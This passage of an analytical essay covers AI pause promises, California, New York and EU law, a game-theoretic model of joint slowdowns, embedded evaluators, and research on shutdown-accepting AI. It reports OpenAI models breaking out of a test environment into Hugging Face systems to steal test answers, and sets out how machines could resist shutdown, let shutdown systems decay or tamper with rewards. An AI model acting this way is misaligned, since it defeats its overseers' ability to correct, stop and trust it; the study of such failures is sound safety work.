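The model's faults also made it easier to hold back. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so releasing it could have hurt the business as well as the public. A model that worked perfectly for its users but could help a few of them build weapons would be harder to hold back. OpenAI's loss was also limited because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. And holding back a release is different from stopping scaling, since the company could go on training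 stronger models.

### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

Governments have started to give AI companies' voluntary frameworks legal force. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so keeping these promises no longer depends only on a company's concern for its reputation.

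Under SB 53, a company can still change its own framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can penalise a company for ignoring a pause clause that is still in force, but not for removing the clause first and explaining why. Had the law applied to a framework containing Anthropic's original promise, Anthropic could still have changed that promise as it did in February 2026, with much the same public explanation.

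Companies can also keep their boldest promises out of the document the law enforces. Anthropic says it meets these legal requirements through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its scaling policy voluntary. Breaking the scaling policy would therefore not automatically break the law, although a misleading statement about it might. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to limit the compliance document to what it is sure to do, which is sensible for the company but leaves the public with a weaker promise.

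Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature originally passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's own policy said. That ban was removed during negotiations with the governor.

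The penalties in both states are small compared with the money at stake. If a delay would cost a company $100 million in sales, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would hardly affect its decision. A penalty would deter the company only if the attorney general could prove many separate violations, or if the company cared much more about the publicity than the money.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms that could spread across society), whatever they have promised. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the code, a company writes its own safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. It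 must send the EU's AI Office any updates to the framework and explain what changed and why.

A company can also rewrite its framework under this system, but it can't remove the legal duty behind it. If the European Commission finds that a new version no longer reduces the risks adequately, it can demand further measures or restrict the model's sale in the EU. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Unlike California's penalty, the maximum fine rises as the company grows, and it would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales.

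## Promises to slow down only if rivals do

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because careless rivals might carry on. A company with that worry can still promise to slow down if its rivals do too, and in 2026 several AI companies and many of their employees moved towards such promises. These promises depend on other companies' behaviour, which the promiser can only partly see.

### A game with two labs

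Suppose two labs each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below combine profit and safety, with lab A's first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down. If A unconditionally promises to slow down, B still races and gets 4, and A gets nothing.

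Under a conditional promise, A slows down only while B does. If A can see exactly what B is doing, B can no longer get 4 and has to choose between 3 and 1.

In practice A might miss some cheating. Suppose that A catches a cheating rival with probability d, and that both labs then go back to racing. Cheating pays

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

Slowing down yields a payoff of 3, so restraint holds once the chance of detecting a violation, d, is at least one third. Monitoring can therefore miss up to two thirds of violations and still work, and a lab that expects to deal with the same rival for years may need even less monitoring.

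False alarms raise the minimum d. If monitoring wrongly flags an honest lab with probability f and the deal then ends, honesty yields only 3 − 2f, and d has to be at least (1 + 2f)/3. With f at 10 percent, d has to be at least 40 percent. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a similar reason that a conditional pause isn't simply an easier version of an unconditional one. A conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

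Good monitoring also isn't enough to start a slowdown. If each lab expects the other to race, racing is still its best response, however high d is.

There are more labs than the two in the game. If five labs each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a deal, the chance that all five keep it is only 59 percent. The game also leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. People who have downloaded these models can go on improving them without having signed anything, and no monitor can watch all of those people.

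The game also assumes that a cheater loses its advantage when its rival finds out. If a caught cheater keeps enough of a lead to get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection, d, has to be at least one half to deter cheating. If the payoff is 3, detection has to be certain, and above 3 no amount of monitoring is enough. A lab that secretly built a model able to speed up its own research might well be in that position.

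### From a researchers' pledge to a speed limit

Under a proposal from May 2026, researchers rather than companies would pledge to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months once N people in every leading lab had signed. They could take leave or work only on safety. A website would publish the count for each lab without naming the lab, so signers could see how close the threshold was.

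Nobody would have to walk out alone, which also made the 2023 OpenAI staff letter attractive. But requiring N signatures at every lab gives the least willing lab a veto. The proposed list included Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might get into trouble with the Chinese government. Foreign researchers in the United States could lose their visas along with their jobs. The proposer hoped someone else would run the scheme, but there is no sign that anyone has.

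In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes its main offer: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The Institute argued that a pause by one lab would only change who was in front. It wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and noted that someone would have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides. Because "we expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, the company could fail to pause without breaking a promise.

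An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a country or the world.

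The letter came after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the "Critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm that it had, but it shut down and locked away the unreleased model involved.

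Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the one at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He proposed three steps:

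1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

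Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman also hinted at a safety pact between companies in an interview with Fortune (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026), and two days later he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

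In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on the plan and described the steps Anthropic had already taken. The law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap as a sign of commercial pressure, though Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time.

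| Proposal | What its author does now | What waits on others |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pledge, May | Signs | Stopping work for K months |
| Anthropic, June | Holds talks about coordination | Slowing down or pausing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Asks for government help | Any slowdown |
| Amodei, September | Admits embedded evaluators | Common limits, then global ones |
| Altman, September | Promises evaluators, writes safety cases before big training runs | Shared industry standards |
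| Musk, September | Agrees in public | Everything else |
| Amodei, November | Waits 14 days, delays the next model by at least six weeks, pauses new releases | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and legal limits on capability |

Most entries in the middle column involve little sacrifice. The exceptions are mainly Anthropic's steps in November, but even these are voluntary, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

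The June offer has also become harder to interpret, because in November Amodei wrote that he continued to think stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic could still join a short joint pause and call it pacing. But a rival deciding whether to stop first would want to know whether Anthropic would follow, and the two statements suggest different answers.

### What embedded evaluators can see

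The game's outcome depends on d. The main proposal for raising d is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab for long periods, much as bank supervisors in some countries have desks in the banks they oversee. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

METR, the non-profit that had earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, was the first to get this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

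METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can redact information that isn't public. METR can disclose when Anthropic has done this and whether a finding depends heavily on the missing material. METR's first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely.

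OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A rival needs to know whether a lab is keeping a deal, and a yes or no from a trusted evaluator would be enough. Redactions are tolerable as long as they don't hide that answer. Delays in reporting are more serious, because a lab that cheats for two months before anyone may report it keeps two months of progress.

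Some promises are also much easier to check than others. An evaluator with good access would probably notice a large training run that was supposed to be on hold, since it occupies many chips for weeks. A team using a new model for forbidden research on day ten of a 14-day wait would be harder to notice, because other teams may be using the same model for safety work. A breach of a limit on the overall rate of progress would be even harder to detect. METR tried to measure something close to that rate at Anthropic and found that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. The d for a secret training run might be well above one third while the d for a breach of a speed limit is below it.

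So far METR has agreed to assess risk. Nobody has asked it to certify to one lab that another is showing restraint, although its presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI makes it an obvious candidate.

### Is a joint slowdown legal?

The game has the same payoffs as a cartel, with "keep prices high" in place of "slow down". American antitrust law is meant to break up cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts hold some kinds illegal without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause this way.

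The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A lab that pauses alone under public pressure faces little risk because it makes no agreement. If each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact between labs, which carries the most risk. The features that would raise d, such as duties to notify rivals and penalties for defecting, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

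Safety may not work as a defence either. Engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI might be different enough to persuade a judge, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI can begin without one. He is right about evaluators and safety cases, which each company can adopt alone, but that doesn't help companies set a binding joint limit. Constantin notes that companies can't ask for an equivalent waiver in Europe, because the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

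Felstead's preferred solution is a statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold. A company that stops would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Do the companies mean it?

Anthropic called for a slowdown two months before selling shares to the public, and OpenAI was also considering a share sale, though it postponed the sale beyond 2026. Some critics concluded that warnings about dangerous AI were advertising, or a way to get governments to shut out smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Experts with no stake worry too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw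 at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence about the promise, because people can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer a remedy that suits them. A joint slowdown would keep the leading labs ahead and lower their costs. The steps Anthropic announced in November are better evidence about the promise, since the company had by then listed and sold its shares. But the delay didn't trouble investors, so it may not have been much of a sacrifice.

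### What about China?

A deal among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking agreements with it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranks possible deals by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

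Mowshowitz, usually one of Anthropic's sterner critics, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each legal wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next generation of models by its full length, four generations would use up eight to twelve months, or roughly the whole lead. Some progress would continue during each wait, so the actual delay should be shorter, and tighter chip controls might slow China too. Still, a speed limit that only American labs obey can probably last a few generations of models at most.

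President Trump has also pushed back against a slowdown, and his administration doesn't want to lose ground to China. Anthropic's second step needs government support, but it is the step the government is least enthusiastic about.

### Waiting as a way never to act

If every lab promises to slow down when the others do, they can all race forever without breaking their promises. In the game, this is the outcome in which each lab expects the other to race.

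Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic adopts only a trivial wait of 14 days and makes the useful wait, 60 to 90 days, conditional on rivals doing the same. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that point by 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. He argues that someone who may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

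The alternative is to stop whatever rivals do, which critics call "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Scott Alexander doubts that stopping alone would help. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. The dispute is mainly over what those companies should do if both fail. Alexander wants to keep open the option of building a lead and using it to work on safety at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin (2026) answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is the same plan as racing in practice, because everyone who races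 believes they are the good guys.

Irving proposes that a lab stop work on new capabilities without waiting for others, and resume if they don't follow. The lab announces that it has stopped, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves people to safety and products.

In the two-lab game, slowing down first could be a good bet. A lab that slows down alone for one round gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. If its rival then joins for ten rounds, each lab gets 2 more per round than it would by racing, or 20 more in total. Going first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the rival joining is above 5 percent. This calculation fails if one round is enough for the rival to gain a permanent lead, so the first pause should be short and come while the labs are still close together.

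Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks looks a little like Irving's pause, although Amodei hasn't made its length depend on what rivals do. If OpenAI or Google began a comparable delay before Anthropic's ends, that would be the first real evidence that one lab's restraint can lead another to slow down.

### What the bills in Congress would require

A law could replace much of this trust. Suppose monitoring catches only one cheat in five. The threat of a return to racing is then too weak, because cheating still has an average payoff of 3.4, compared with 3 for slowing down. A fine of 5 for a caught cheater would lower the average to 3 (4 − 0.2 × 5), even if the other lab never went back to racing.

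Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. The publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place, as Amodei also wants.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
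|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

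Requiring approval before release would not stop a lab from using a new model internally to build the next one, which is the part of the race Amodei most wants to slow. His outline would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and would let testers block training as well as release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this outline. Its evaluators would answer to the government instead of working by agreement with the company. Its speed limit would apply to every American lab at once, which would also remove most of the antitrust problem.

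The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

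## The theory of machines that accept being switched off

Laws bind the people who build AI systems, as do agreements between companies. If a system could interfere with its own off switch, people would also need the system to leave the switch alone. Since about 2010, researchers have been trying to work out what goals would let a machine do useful work and still accept shutdown.

### Why most goals favour staying on

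A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

Words like "goal" and "prefer" describe only how a system chooses. A chess program has a goal in this sense if it reliably picks moves that lead to checkmate, whatever is going on inside it.

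In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved theorems suggesting that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves a choice of three others. If we rank the four at random, one of those three will come first 75 percent of the time.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what holds for most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular machine will behave, because developers don't choose a model's goals at random. It also argues that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is not itself a catastrophe, and that feasible technical fixes might remove the problem.

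### A machine that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to serve one person's interests but doesn't know exactly what they are. When the robot considers an action, such as booking her a flight, it can act at once and bypass its off switch, tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Shutdown is worth 0, whoever causes it.

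Suppose the flight is worth 3 to her if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't, and the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she does. Booking at once is worth 1.0 on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2). If the robot waits, and she knows what she wants, the booking goes ahead only if she wants the flight, so waiting is worth 1.8 on average (0.6 × 3). The robot gains from a working switch because it learns from her decision whether she wants the flight.

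| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.54 |
| 95 percent | 2.75 | 2.85 | About 2.56 |

If the person never errs, the robot always does at least as well by waiting for her as by acting, but the advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 as the robot grows more confident. If she makes the wrong call one time in ten, the robot does better by ignoring her once its confidence passes about 86 percent. At 95 percent confidence, it would defer only if she erred less than about 3.4 percent of the time.

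Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats its next best option by

σ²r − |μ|c

where c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and r measures how closely her decisions follow the action's real value to her. As the robot learns more, σ² shrinks towards zero. If she still makes mistakes, c does not, and eventually the robot loses by waiting.

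Sometimes a machine should ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the machine has to judge whether the person is competent to make that decision, and a machine that outperforms people at most tasks might conclude that nobody is. If a machine defers because it is uncertain, it will defer less as it becomes more certain, and more capable machines will often have better grounds for certainty.

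A developer could keep the robot artificially unsure of what the person wants, but this would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those, and then decide for itself.

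Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already warned in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a machine can be unsure about the wrong thing. If developers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and test both, while resisting anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the machine seriously considers that its whole approach may be mistaken.

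Later work has made the game more realistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person signals what she wants and the robot uses machine learning to estimate her preferences. If she is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences, so a learning method that produces a single confident estimate is a poor choice. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer to the person more often or less often.

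### Paying a machine not to care

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could get control of the detonator or the person first. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues framed this as a problem about a shutdown button. They wanted to give a machine a goal that would make it shut down when someone pressed the button, but give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. Any machines it built should also obey the button. Until the button was pressed, the machine should do its normal job.

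A fixed reward for shutting down can give a machine a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. If the normal job is worth 10 to the machine and shutting down is worth 2, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends a version of the design in which shutting down is worth more, because a machine that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of harming people. The paper treats the risk of manipulation as real but not very serious. That view seems most plausible if the machine can easily reach its own button, since it then has no need to frighten anyone into pressing it.

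Soares and colleagues examined a reward that adjusts itself. When someone presses the button, the machine receives the value of shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected value of the normal job if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if someone does

If the job is worth 10 to the machine and shutdown is worth 2, the correction is 8, and the machine gets 10 either way. If the job becomes worth 1,000, the correction rises to 998. In the earlier inequality for presidents and founders, the correction keeps E (the payoff from leaving) equal to B (the gain from staying), however large B becomes. For the same effect, a president would need a pension that grew whenever the office became more valuable.

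Unfortunately, the correction also compensates the machine for damage to the switch. Suppose the machine is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery respond to the button takes a little effort, which uses up 0.1 of the job's value. If the machinery doesn't respond, a shutdown is worth −50.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
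| Value of shutdown before the correction | 2 | −50 |
| Correction | 7.9 | 60 |
| What the machine gets either way | 9.9 | 10 |

The machine leaves the shutdown system disconnected because the larger correction fully offsets the loss from a bad shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that the machine won't give up any of its performance on the job, however little, to keep that system working, so it accepts the button but lets it decay.

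The machine can also have an odd reason to press the button. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the job is worth 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. The machine could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the job's expected value "if nobody presses" would be 10. The correction would guarantee the machine 10 on tails as well, so building the arm would raise its expected value from 5 to 10.

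*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every situation where a machine that maximises a single running total of reward can tamper with how people reward it. In these situations, shutting down gives the machine no further reward, while tampering gives it more than twice the best ordinary reward at every later step.

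The proof does not rule out a machine that ranks its values in strict order, so that no amount of success at its job could make up for blocking the switch. Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining them with incomplete preferences and the robot's uncertainty from the off-switch game. The paper requires that when a person wants the machine to shut down, blocking the shutdown is always the worse choice. But Soares and colleagues point out that a machine told to preserve its shutdown system above everything else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that the system still worked.

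### Why useful agents care about the button

Thornley's three theorems apply to a wider range of machines, including ones that don't maximise a single total. They require only that a machine choose consistently in certain ways and think at least one step ahead.

According to his first theorem, a machine that loses nothing by trying will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the other outcome.

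His second theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to have no preference between early and late shutdown. Imagine a research agent that can discover between zero and five facts before shutdown, whether shutdown comes early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent can always rank two outcomes or call them equal, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. It will have a preference in at least 30, and therefore often a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

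The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should sometimes accept less now for more later, for example by giving up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow morning and running until the evening without discovering anything. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow morning, if that lets it discover the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to prevent shutdown, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

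*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that arguments of this kind need further assumptions to show that a catastrophe is likely. This is fair, because an agent that tries to stop people pressing a button may fail. The theorems are still useful as a checklist, because a machine that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

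In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the condition that the agent can compare everything. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent and everything it does before it shuts down.

He defines a preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. A person might waver between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still waver when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. No improvement, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

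An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be useless. Thornley replies that real actions only change the odds of an early or late shutdown, so the agent can compare two actions separately for each possible shutdown time. His example is an agent that has gone wrong and cares only about making paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early shutdown | 90 percent | 10 percent |
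| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. For a POST agent, resisting means one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. It gives no weight to making a late shutdown more likely, so it allows the shutdown. The argument works even though the agent's goal is bad, and it would still work if the late shutdown came after a million paperclips.

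POST agents can still invest for the future. Under Thornley's full rule, an agent adds up an option's value for each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. Taking the $1 scores 2, because the user gets $1 whether or not the agent is shut down early. Waiting scores 3, because the user gets nothing if the agent is shut down early and $3 if it isn't, so the agent waits.

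But ignoring the odds of shutdown can lead the agent to make worse choices. If the later payment were $1.50, the agent would take the dollar now, even with a 99 percent chance of still running when the payment arrived. Developers could reduce this problem by training the agent to give later shutdown times more weight, but they would have to choose the weights without knowing the risks of every future task.

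### Training a lack of preference

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always pick whichever action scores best. Thornley's method, DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Under this method, the agent also can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best by varying its choice at random.

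Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents moving around a grid. They learned to pursue their goals well at each trajectory length and to choose randomly between lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their grid agents were 11 or 18 percent more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm.

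The language models then faced a choice unlike any in their training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability of doing so from 62 to 30 percent for a Qwen model, and from 42 to 23 percent for a Llama model. Before training, giving something up was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards it was the most likely choice on 1 percent of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama. In theory a POST agent never makes this sacrifice, so 30 percent is still far too high, but the effect of training did carry over to an unfamiliar task.

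Thornley considers several ways the theory could fail. One is that agents with gaps in their preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. A capable agent might notice this and fill in the gaps. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it, without changing its preferences.

An agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley thinks the agent would usually copy itself, which is easy, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a capable helper with different preferences would require separate training, which people could watch for. This reply seems weaker for agents that can call on other companies' models, since they don't have to build a helper.

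A subtler problem arises if surviving would teach the agent about its own power. Suppose that if it resisted and was still on later, it would learn that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late (ten paperclips against three) and worse if it comes early, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects such an agent to resist with as little effort as possible, because surviving that way would be even stronger evidence of power, and such weak resistance should rarely succeed. This is reassuring only if people keep shutdown hard to resist.

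*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that remedies like POST carry a high safety tax, meaning developers give up a lot of performance for safety. The grid results suggest otherwise, but an agent on a small grid faces few decisions about risk and timing where ignoring the odds would hurt its performance. If the tax is high in commercial work, companies have the usual competitive reason not to adopt these remedies.

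### What developers ask of their models

Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, after training a system to do what people want and training it to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on their models' intended behaviour concentrate on the first two.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, so the company tries to give its model, Claude, good values. But in the section *Being Broadly Safe*, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when this conflicts with being broadly ethical. Anthropic says this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. If people with proper authority tell Claude to stop an action, it may argue against the instruction, but it should not actively undermine them through deception or sabotage.

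Anthropic argues that a good person in Claude's position would accept this minimal oversight during the current period of AI development, because it may be a critical safeguard. If Claude accepted oversight only because it found this argument convincing, it would have the same weakness as the robot in the off-switch game. It could become sure of its own values and decide that the period had ended. Anthropic ranks oversight above ethics to prevent this, much as a strict order of values would, though training may not instil the ranking as firmly as Anthropic wrote it.

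OpenAI has put more weight on following instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Otherwise, OpenAI would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included self-preservation and evading shutdown among the aims that a model must not pursue for their own sake.

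OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users. It wants this even when some people would object to the outcome, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Under this approach, a model would have to obey a proper instruction to stop, even if it predicted that continuing would do a great deal of good.

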